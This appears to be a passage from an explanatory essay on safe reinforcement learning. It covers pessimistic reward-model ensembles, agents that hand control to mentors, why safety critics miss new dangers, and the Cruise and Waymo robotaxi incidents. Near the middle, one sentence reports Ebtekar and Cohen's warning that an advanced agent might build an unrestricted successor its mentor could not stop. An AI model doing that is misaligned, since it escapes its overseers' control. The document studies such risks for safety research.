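2. Calculate what the current policy would earn under each of them.
3. Select the k models under which it would earn least.
4. Adjust the policy to earn more on average under those k models.

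In the example, N is 4. If k is 2, the agent averages the two lowest predictions, gets 0.05 and asks for help. If k is 3, the average is 0.30 and the agent guesses. When k equals N, the agent uses the average of all the predictions.

Nobody tells the agent that asking for help is safe. Asking for help always earns a reward of 0.25, which a network can predict without using the image, and training tends to favour networks with small weights. All the networks therefore end up predicting 0.25 for help, whatever the image, while their predictions for the other actions differ.

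### Digits, clothes and letters

The researchers trained 2,000 reward models on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. A correct label earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and asking for help earned 0.25. They then showed the agents 10,000 pictures of clothing and 20,800 of letters.

An agent with a single reward model asked for help with the clothing pictures less than 2% of the time. The most cautious agent, which planned for the worst of 20 reward models, asked for help 29% of the time when it planned one policy for all the clothing pictures and 89% of the time when it planned for each picture separately. With letters, the figures were 6% and 68%, respectively.

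Planning for many pictures at once reduces caution because the models' errors cancel out. Suppose one model predicts a reward of 0.9 for guessing on a picture of a boot and 0.1 for guessing on a picture of a shirt, and a second model predicts the reverse. If the agent plans for each picture separately, the worst prediction for guessing is 0.1, which is less than the 0.25 it gets for asking for help, so it asks. If it plans for both together, guessing earns an average of 0.5 under either model, so it guesses every time. Planning for each picture separately suits a single critical decision, but the agent has to repeat the whole optimisation for each picture.

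All the agents still labelled 96% to 99% of new digit images correctly. When the most cautious agent failed to ask for help with a letter, the letter usually resembled a digit, such as an "o" or a "z". Rausch and colleagues' autoencoder made a similar mistake when it accepted unseen digits as familiar.

### Working out what the careful action is

A help button that always gives a reward is much like a fallback rule, so the researchers removed it from the next task to make the careful action harder to find. Labelling a picture with the digit a earned a + 1 if it was correct and lost (a + 2)/9 if it was wrong. A correct 9 earned 10 and a wrong one lost about 1.22, while a correct 0 earned 1 and a wrong one lost only 0.22. If all ten digits are equally likely, every label loses 0.1 on average, so the average gives no reason to prefer one. But lower digits risk a smaller loss, and the cautious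 agents systematically chose them for the pictures of clothing.

In a third task, the help button returned but worked only when the image contained a signal that help was available. Asking for help earned 0.05 with the signal and lost 1.22 without it. On images of clothing, the cautious agents asked for help much more often than the others when it was available. When it was unavailable, they never asked and chose low digits instead. A fixed rule to ask for help when unsure would have picked the worst action in those cases.

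Caution reduced performance on familiar digits in this task. When agents could ask for help and planned separately for each picture, the most cautious agent labelled only 84% of these digits correctly and asked for help with another 10%. An agent that used the average of the models labelled 99% correctly.

The agent also needs enough data to learn which actions are safe. The researchers repeated the first task with some noise in the rewards. When the models had trained on only 1% of the digit images, planning for the worst models did not make the agent ask for help more often, because the models had not learned that asking for help gave a steady reward. With 10% of the images, planning for the worst models did make the agent ask for help more often, and the effect was stronger than with the full set.

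The last task was driving on a small grid with a two-lane road between two ditches. The car earned a reward of 1 for each space it moved forward and lost 2 for each ditch space. Hitting an obstacle reduced its reward by twice its speed. The car could see two spaces ahead but drive up to three spaces per step, so it could go too fast to react to obstacles beyond its view, as Richter and colleagues' car could at a blind corner.

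In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When the researchers allowed them on the road, agents that used the average prediction almost always drove at full speed, because driving fast on the road had always earned high reward. The more cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds. Some of the reward models had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, and the cautious agents planned for those models.

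### The limits of learned caution

The driving agents therefore did have examples of danger. Nobody labelled the ditch collisions as violations, but they reduced the reward, and an obstacle on the road is a new instance of the same danger. The clothing pictures are much less like the training data, but the researchers deliberately defined no rewards for them, so that experiment can show that an agent behaves cautiously, but not that its caution prevents harm.

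The method also accounts only for uncertainty about rewards, so the agent must already know which situations can arise and how each action will change them. On the mopped floor, the reward models would all correctly predict that hitting the wall is bad, but the robot would still assume that 40 centimetres is enough room to brake. Mohammedalamen and colleagues call this prior knowledge a strong assumption and say that dropping it would make the calculation much harder.

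The agent can also be wrong about which action is safe. Suppose the delivery robot has always received a reward of 0 for standing still. All its reward models will then predict 0 for standing still, even under the fire shutter. If their predictions for driving on differ, the cautious choice is to stay there, so the robot makes the same mistake as one whose fallback rule is to stop.

The tasks were small because the method calculates a policy for every state separately. Even for the driving grid, training the 2,000 models took 833 hours of processor time, and the optimisation took another three minutes.

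Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, used neural networks for a larger task in which a robot waters plants but can observe its rewards in only half of a room. An agent with a single reward model learned to water plants correctly in both halves. But when the unobserved half also contained cacti, the agent watered them about as often as the ordinary plants, although watering a cactus carried a hidden penalty of 1.

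The researchers then tested k-of-N planning with an ensemble of 500 reward models. Here the agent could observe the results of watering both plants and cacti, and the other half of the room also contained unfamiliar plants. The cautious agents watered the unfamiliar plants up to five times less often than the agent with a single model, and watered ordinary plants at least as often as before.

The fivefold reduction comes from one of the five unfamiliar types. The ordinary agent watered that type about four times per episode but rarely or never watered the other four, so there was little room for improvement on those. The agent had also seen that watering a cactus was bad, so the test doesn't show how cautious it would have been if every plant it had seen had benefited from water.

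*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) proves that another algorithm for such problems converges to the policy with the best worst-case outcome, even if the agent can never observe some of the rewards.

### Why an agent needs a mentor

Pressing the help button in the digit task gave the agent a reward of 0.25, but no one provided help. A mentor, by contrast, is a person or trusted policy that chooses the action when the agent asks for help.

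Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, explain why an agent may need help. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without further information, the agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and it can't undo a wrong choice.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, an agent that can ask a mentor for help must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided it. An agent can ask less and less often and still stay safe only under additional assumptions about its world or its mentor.

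### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, assume that the agent's list of possible world-models, which can be infinite, includes the true one. Each model predicts observations and rewards, and the agent updates each model's probability as evidence comes in. It then selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best.

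Suppose a delivery robot assigns probabilities of 70%, 20% and 6% to three models of a building, with the remaining 4% spread over others. A shortcut has a value of 0.9 in the first model, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third, while the usual corridor has a value of 0.6 in all three. If β is 0.8, the robot considers only the first two models and takes the shortcut, whose lowest value in those models is 0.8. If β is 0.95, it must also consider the third model, so it uses the corridor.

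The agent hands control to its mentor if even its best policy has a worst-case value of zero, or if the mentor might do much better. To check the second condition, the agent picks a world-model and a model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It hands over control if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin.

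Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened, including ones that nobody has thought of. For the open hatch, it works as follows:

1. The agent's list includes a model that is identical to the true world until the robot drives over a hatch, after which all rewards are zero.
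2. Before the robot reaches a hatch, this model makes the same predictions as the true one, so no evidence can count against it.
3. If β is close enough to 1, the model therefore stays among those the agent considers.
4. Driving over the hatch then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or hands over.

The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause an event E has this limit:

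$$P(\text{agent causes } E \text{ first}) \le \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

Here w_E is the probability the agent initially assigns to the model in which E ends all rewards. If w_E is one in a million and 1 − β is one in a hundred million, the probability is at most 1%.

This protection does not require a catastrophe to happen first. In Saunders and colleagues' method, the human overseer had to recognise a catastrophic action in time to block it. Cohen and Hutter's mentor only has to avoid such actions while in control, which may be easier, since people can avoid some dangers without recognising every path to them. The agent can also outperform its mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two familiar actions and one gives twice the reward, the agent learns to favour that one.

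### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies this design. Its agent uses the average over all its world-models instead of the worst case. True rewards range from 0 to 1, but the agent's models also allow a reward of −L, where L is a large number. Once the agent is used to high rewards, trying something new could improve them only slightly and, according to its models, could bring a reward of −L.

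Suppose the agent believes there is a probability p that it will receive −L at every step from now on. Otherwise it can earn at most 1 per step, so the value V that it predicts has an upper limit:

$$V \le (1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) = 1-(L+1)\,p$$

The agent hands over to a mentor when the value of its best policy is −1 or below. This must happen if p is at least 2/(L+1) for every option the agent has. If L is 999, that threshold is 0.2%. If only one option carries that risk, the agent avoids it and stays in control.

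The agent also hands control to its mentors at random times so that it can learn from what they do. These periods of mentor control become longer but start less often. By the capability theorem, the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at nearly every step. The number of steps on which it does noticeably worse grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the total, or more slowly. If the total grows a thousandfold, the number of poor steps therefore grows at most roughly a hundredfold, and their share falls to about a tenth of what it was, or less.

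This can take a very long time. In the theorem, the probability of starting a random handover at step t is t^(−1/3), and each handover lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the delivery robot makes ten decisions a second. After about a day, at step one million, the mentor would still be in control about 70% of the time. After about three years of continuous work, at step one billion, the mentor's share would have fallen to about 26%.

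The safety theorem again concerns events that have never happened. The agent considers every world that a computer program can simulate and gives shorter programs more weight. It therefore takes seriously the possibility that an event E will be followed by −L for ever, especially if E is easy to describe. The agent will never be the first to cause E if L is large enough:

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a fixed constant. Each extra bit of K(E) doubles the L the designers need. Without the constant, an event with a K(E) of 10 bits requires an L of about a thousand, and one with a K(E) of 30 bits requires about a billion.

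Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, Golden Handcuffs can learn from several mentors and has a limit on how slowly it learns. Its safety guarantee also doesn't weaken when the true world is more complicated.

### What counts as a simple event

A simple program can detect from sensor readings the first time the robot exceeds a certain speed. Detecting the first time it injures somebody takes a more complicated program, because the program would have to recognise an injury in camera images. For any fixed L, the guarantee does not cover sufficiently complicated catastrophes.

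The guarantee is slightly broader than this suggests, because the description only has to pick out the right moment. A program that recognises fire shutters would be long, but one that detects when the top half of the image goes dark could be short. If the top half had never gone dark before, a large enough L would make the agent hand over as the shutter came down.

The same rule also applies to harmless moments. "Step one million" is a short description, so with a large enough L the agent would have to call a mentor at that step even if nothing unusual was happening. A larger L protects against more complicated dangers but produces more of these interruptions. It can also block useful new actions. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent may never attempt something that none of the mentors can achieve, because achieving it would be a new event.

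### The cost of the guarantees

No computer can run Golden Handcuffs exactly, because its calculations involve every possible program. Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only with a very simple list of worlds. Both papers prove theorems and report no experiments. Ebtekar and Cohen hope neural networks can approximate their Golden Handcuffs agent, since some researchers think these networks already favour simple explanations in a similar way. However, the theorems would not automatically apply to the approximation.

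Plaut and colleagues avoid beliefs about possible worlds and rely on similarity between situations instead. In their 2024 paper, they assume that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$\big|\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))\big| \le c\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here μ is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at this step, m(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, and c is a constant. If c is 0.001 per centimetre, copying what the mentor did 5 centimetres away changes the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most half a percentage point. The agent asks for help when it is too far from any situation in which the mentor has shown it what to do.

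Their 2025 paper proves that an agent of this type can get nearly as much reward as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. But the upper limit on the agent's total shortfall grows with the number of steps T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the limit on the average shortfall therefore takes about 64 times as many steps with two dimensions, and about four million times as many with ten.

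The assumption also fails if two situations look the same to the agent but require different actions. A robot that can't detect water can't tell the mopped floor from the dry one, so it will not ask for help.

All these guarantees also depend on the mentor being available immediately. In Maguire and colleagues' slower driving tests, a remote driver would typically have had about one second after the alarm to look at the screen, understand the problem and brake.

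The mentor must also act safely after taking over from the agent, which may have left the mentor in a difficult position. Ebtekar and Cohen say this needs further study. They also warn that an advanced agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, and that a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

Both designs allow the mentor to be a trusted program, such as a fallback rule, which could respond much faster than a person.

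## Why examples of danger leave new dangers uncovered

A fallback rule can step in faster than a person, but its designers wrote it for the dangers they had in mind, and a recovery policy learns from the dangers in its data. Maguire and colleagues claim that both will fail in significantly novel events. They did not test this claim, but one argument for it starts from what a safety critic's training measures and doesn't depend on the details of any one system.

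### Two critics that fit the same data

Training adjusts a critic Q to reduce its average squared error on the N recorded transitions:

$$\text{error}(Q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Q(s_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2$$

Here y_i is the target value for the i-th recorded state and action. The sum includes only states in the log, so the critic's estimate for any other state can take any value without increasing the error.

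Suppose the delivery robot measures the distance to the wall and the brightness of the floor ahead, and every recording comes from a corridor with a pale floor. Critic A uses only the distance. Critic B uses the distance too, but gives a value of 0.80 whenever the next stretch of floor is dark. With a discount factor of 0.8, their values for driving straight on are as follows:

| Situation | In the data? | Correct value | Critic A | Critic B |
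|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall 1 step ahead | Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wall 3 steps ahead | Yes | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Wall 20 steps ahead | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Open hatch 1 step ahead, wall 20 steps ahead | No | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Dark doormat 1 step ahead, wall 20 steps ahead | No | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Both critics have a training error of zero, so the recordings give no basis for choosing between them. With a risk threshold of 0.3, a robot with critic A drives into the hatch, while one with critic B switches to its recovery policy. But critic B also rates a doormat as too risky to cross, so it isn't better in general. Another million recordings from the same corridors would only add examples for which both critics give the same estimates.

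The critic the designers get therefore depends on the network's structure, its random starting values and the training procedure. Training tends to favour simple functions, and ignoring the floor is simpler than reacting to it, so critic A may be more likely. Mohammedalamen and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in real networks, where reward models trained on the same digits made different predictions about clothing.

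A critic may still generalise well to a new danger, as critic B does at the hatch. But its designers can't tell from the training error whether it will. They would have to test it on a hatch, which they can only do if they have already thought of hatches as a possible danger.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the same gap in engineering terms. Engineers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, and the training data cover only part of it. The paper gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the detector may not learn it from the few training images that contain it. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. Such gaps arise partly because some data are too expensive or dangerous to collect.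 This matters especially for examples of danger, because some dangers, such as fires, are much harder to stage repeatedly than collisions with a wall.

In the hatch example, the correct risk of driving over an open hatch was always 0.80, and only the mix of situations changed. Hodge and colleagues call this a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the correct answer for each input, p(y|x), stays the same. The maze in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, where harmless lava became deadly, is a harder case because the correct answer for a familiar input changed. Every critic that fitted the old data perfectly would be wrong.

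### When the signal and the response both get worse

A missed warning is only one way for a new danger to cause harm, because the response may also be wrong. Suppose an agent is in a dangerous situation. Its chance of harm, h, is:

$$h = (1-d)\,u + d\,f$$

Here d is the chance that the agent detects the danger in time, u is the chance of harm if the task policy carries on, and f is the chance of harm after the recovery policy or fallback rule takes over. A warning that comes too late counts as no detection. The table compares a known danger with a new one, using invented figures:

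| Danger | d | u | f | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14 |
| New | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72 |

Without a safety mechanism, the known danger and the new one would each have a 0.9 chance of causing harm. The mechanism removes 84% of that risk for the known danger but only 20% for the new one.

Improving the detector alone doesn't help much here. If d for the new danger rose from 0.6 to 0.95 but the response stayed as poor, h would fall only from 0.72 to about 0.62. If d stayed at 0.6 but the response became as good as it is for the known danger, h would fall to 0.42.

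The formula can also be written as h = u − d(u − f), so detection helps only to the extent that the response is safer than carrying on. If the response is more dangerous, a better detector increases the harm. Suppose the delivery robot would have a 20% chance of damage if it drove on under the fire shutter, and a 90% chance if it stopped there. A detector that works 95% of the time and triggers a stop would raise the robot's risk from 20% to about 87%.

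Earlier experiments give some reason to expect both d and f to get worse. SEVI's critic missed more unsafe runs after fairly ordinary changes, and Recovery RL's robots often had accidents after the recovery policy took over, even with dangers they had trained on. But no experiment described so far measured d and f separately for a new kind of danger, so the size of any drop is unknown.

An average over many dangers can hide the drop. With these figures, the average h is 0.140 if all the dangerous situations are known and 0.146 if one in a hundred is new. An ordinary test is unlikely to reveal so small a difference.

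### A thousand trips without an accident

Designers might reply that a robot has proved itself if it has worked for a long time without an accident. Statisticians have a simple way to calculate how much such a record proves. Suppose the delivery robot completes n independent test trips without an accident, and its true accident rate is p per trip. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

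$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a robot that has made 1,000 trips without an accident probably has an accident rate no higher than about 0.3% per trip. At that rate, it would have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 trips without an accident (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). To lower the limit to one accident in 100,000 trips, the robot would need about 300,000 trips without one.

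The limit applies only to situations drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose one trip in 2,000 in the test building passes an open hatch, and the robot always falls in. The robot has a 61% chance of completing its 1,000 test trips without passing a hatch. The limit of 0.3% still holds in that building, where the true accident rate is 0.05%. If the robot then moves to a building where workers leave hatches open on one trip in ten, its accident rate is at least 10%, more than thirty times the limit.

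The trips also have to be independent. If the robot made the same 20 trips 50 times each under identical conditions, the record provides little more evidence than 20 trips would, and the limit is about 14% instead of 0.3%.

### Dangers made to order

Designers can add to the offline data by producing rare dangers in a simulator, if they can simulate them, instead of waiting for them to happen. An agent trained on enough different dangers might also learn something general about danger and cope with ones nobody simulated. The earlier gridworld agents that Kenton and colleagues cited give some support to this idea, at least for similar grids.

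*Reconnaissance for Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues, 2021) presents a method built around a simulator that deliberately generates rare, dangerous events. It splits the problem into two Markov decision processes (MDPs), the mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem. In the reconnaissance MDP, the agent ignores its task and learns a threat function, which is much like a safety critic. In the planning MDP, it learns the task but may choose only actions whose threat is below a limit. If no action is below the limit, it takes the one with the lowest threat.

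The details are in an earlier version of the work. There, Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues (2019), in *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP*, estimated the threat by assuming that the agent would follow a fixed baseline policy after its next action. In fact it goes on choosing its own actions, and the small risks of doing so add up. To keep the total discounted risk below c, the researchers therefore set a stricter limit x on each action:

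$$x = \frac{c}{1+\beta+\beta^2+\dots+\beta^{T-1}}$$

Here β is the discount factor for danger and T is the number of steps. If c is 0.1 and β is 0.9, the limit in a long episode is about 0.01. The proof requires an accurate threat function and a baseline policy that is safe enough. In the experiments, the baseline policy steered and changed speed at random, so the researchers did not claim that it was safe.

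They trained the threat function with one obstacle at a time, either a stationary point or a moving object. They simulated 10,000 five-step paths from each of 100,000 starting situations, a billion paths in total. Nobody could stage that many near-collisions with a real robot. When several obstacles are present, the agent adds up their threats. If three objects pose risks of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, the chance of hitting any of them is at most 0.06. The agent treats a wall as a row of stationary points, so the same function works for a wall of any shape.

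In one task, the agent had to drive round a circuit, and in another it had to leave a room full of moving objects. The researchers then changed the circuit and the number of objects. The table gives the share of runs with a crash for their method, for an agent trained with a heavy penalty for danger, and for a planner that searched three or four steps ahead:

| Environment | Threat function | Heavy penalty | Planner |
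|---|---|---|---|
| Training circuit | 0% | 40% | 35% |
| Narrower circuit | 0% | 99% | 55% |
| Circular circuit | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Room with 8 objects (training) | 0% | 24% | 20% |
| Room with 3 objects | 0% | 17% | 5% |
| Room with 15 objects | 2% | 51% | 45% |

This is good evidence that manufactured dangers can produce caution that carries over to new places. But the agent was safer partly because it did less. Its reward fell from 1,439 on the training circuit to 377 on the narrower one and 130 on the circular one, where the planner earned 351 without crashing. If the 0% crash rate came from 100 runs, the true rate could still be 3%.

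The method generalised because every new environment consisted of familiar parts. A different circuit is a different arrangement of the same stationary points, so all of these tests covered new instances of familiar dangers. An open hatch is neither type of obstacle, and adding up the threats from the walls would still give that spot a low threat value. The simulator could have included hatches only if the researchers had thought to add them.

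### Simulated floods and tornadoes

Newer simulators may reduce this dependence on the designers' foresight. In 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo announced a generative simulator that produces driving scenes as both camera images and lidar data, the distance measurements from a car's laser scanners. According to The Decoder, it is based on Genie 3, a world model that Google DeepMind had trained on a large, varied collection of videos. Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on a company's own driving data can't go beyond what its cars have encountered, whereas videos from elsewhere also show things they haven't.

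The example scenes that Waymo (2026) published include a tornado, a large fire, and a flooded suburban street with floating furniture. If practice in such scenes works, a company can train its cars on dangers missing from its driving records. This is a serious reply to the data-coverage argument, because the variety of scenes comes from far more recorded experience than any robotics team could collect.

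But to teach a car to drive safely in a flood, a simulator has to produce a realistic picture and also predict what the car's actions will lead to, such as whether its wheels will lose their grip at a given depth. Seo and colleagues' world model got such a prediction badly wrong, and an agent that practised in it would have learned that a forbidden area was harmless. Measuring the benefit of generated scenes would require comparing cars trained with them to cars trained without them.

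Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm in November 2026 and caused traffic jams. This is only weak evidence against generative simulators, because it doesn't establish that those cars had practised in simulated floods, and a car that stops in front of deep water may be doing the right thing.

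Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Once designers simulate a danger, it is in the training data and no longer new, so training leaves significantly novel events uncovered almost by definition. Simulators can't change that, but they can change how often an agent meets such events. There is good evidence that artificially varying the training data helps with dangers made of familiar parts, but its benefit for new kinds of danger is still mostly unproven.

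### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

Two incidents with driverless taxis show what can go wrong when a company sets the response in advance. They therefore bear on fallback rules rather than on reinforcement learning as such.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed what happened next from the investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

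| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at about 30 kilometres per hour and identifies a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 5.8 | It detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car dragged her for about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then.

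The car was carrying out a safety manoeuvre. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its software chose a response to each collision from the collision's type, location on the car and apparent severity, often pulling over and otherwise staying where it was. Here it misclassified a frontal collision with a person on the ground as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of staying where it was. Several fallback rules let a system suit its response to the danger, but only if it identifies the danger correctly, which is hardest in a new situation.

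Another prepared rule limited the harm. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel slip, which triggered a rule to slow down and stop. Without that rule, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. The rule worked even though the car never identified the cause of the slip. This is a point in favour of rules that respond to something general, such as the car not moving as expected.

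The novelty of the situation is debatable. Some Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect the car to keep track of a pedestrian in such an accident. Koopman replies that an acceptably safe car has to respond reasonably to most mishaps that other people cause. He also points out that the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The accident was therefore partly an ordinary failure to react in time.

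Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with this software once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, ruling out a fault that occurs once in 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles of driving in which the fault never occurred. Cruise instead found the fault through the accident, then updated the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was.

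### When every car asks for help at once

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging if its car had waited for remote confirmation before moving again. Waymo's cars had a similar rule for a much milder danger, and a power cut overloaded the system with confirmation requests.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases they also ask a remote assistant to confirm it is safe to go, and wait for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the sudden rise in requests created a backlog.

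Waiting for confirmation is safe when one car does it, but not when hundreds do it in the same streets. Suppose ten assistants can each answer one request a minute, and 15 cars a minute ask for help. The queue grows by five cars a minute, so after an hour 300 are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait half an hour. In the harm formula, f rises with the number of cars that need help.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that its 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes between noon and 11 p.m., and that in more than 96% of these the car later drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops as cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand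 at least 63 times.

The stops affected people outside the cars. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times in about five hours, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. SFMTA cautions that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

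Philip Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The figures support him, since dark traffic lights were a known danger and the cars' response to them usually worked. The new problem was that so many cars needed an assistant within the same few hours. Engineers could have tested one car at a dark junction thousands of times without discovering this, because the problem arises only when the same event makes many cars request help at once.

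The power cut also matters for agents that rely on a mentor, because a disaster that confuses one agent is likely to confuse many others at once. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the robotics researcher Missy Cummings calls for regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. These changes should help in another power cut. Koopman wants regulators to require proof that robotaxi companies could also handle an earthquake, which might cut off the communications that remote assistance depends on.
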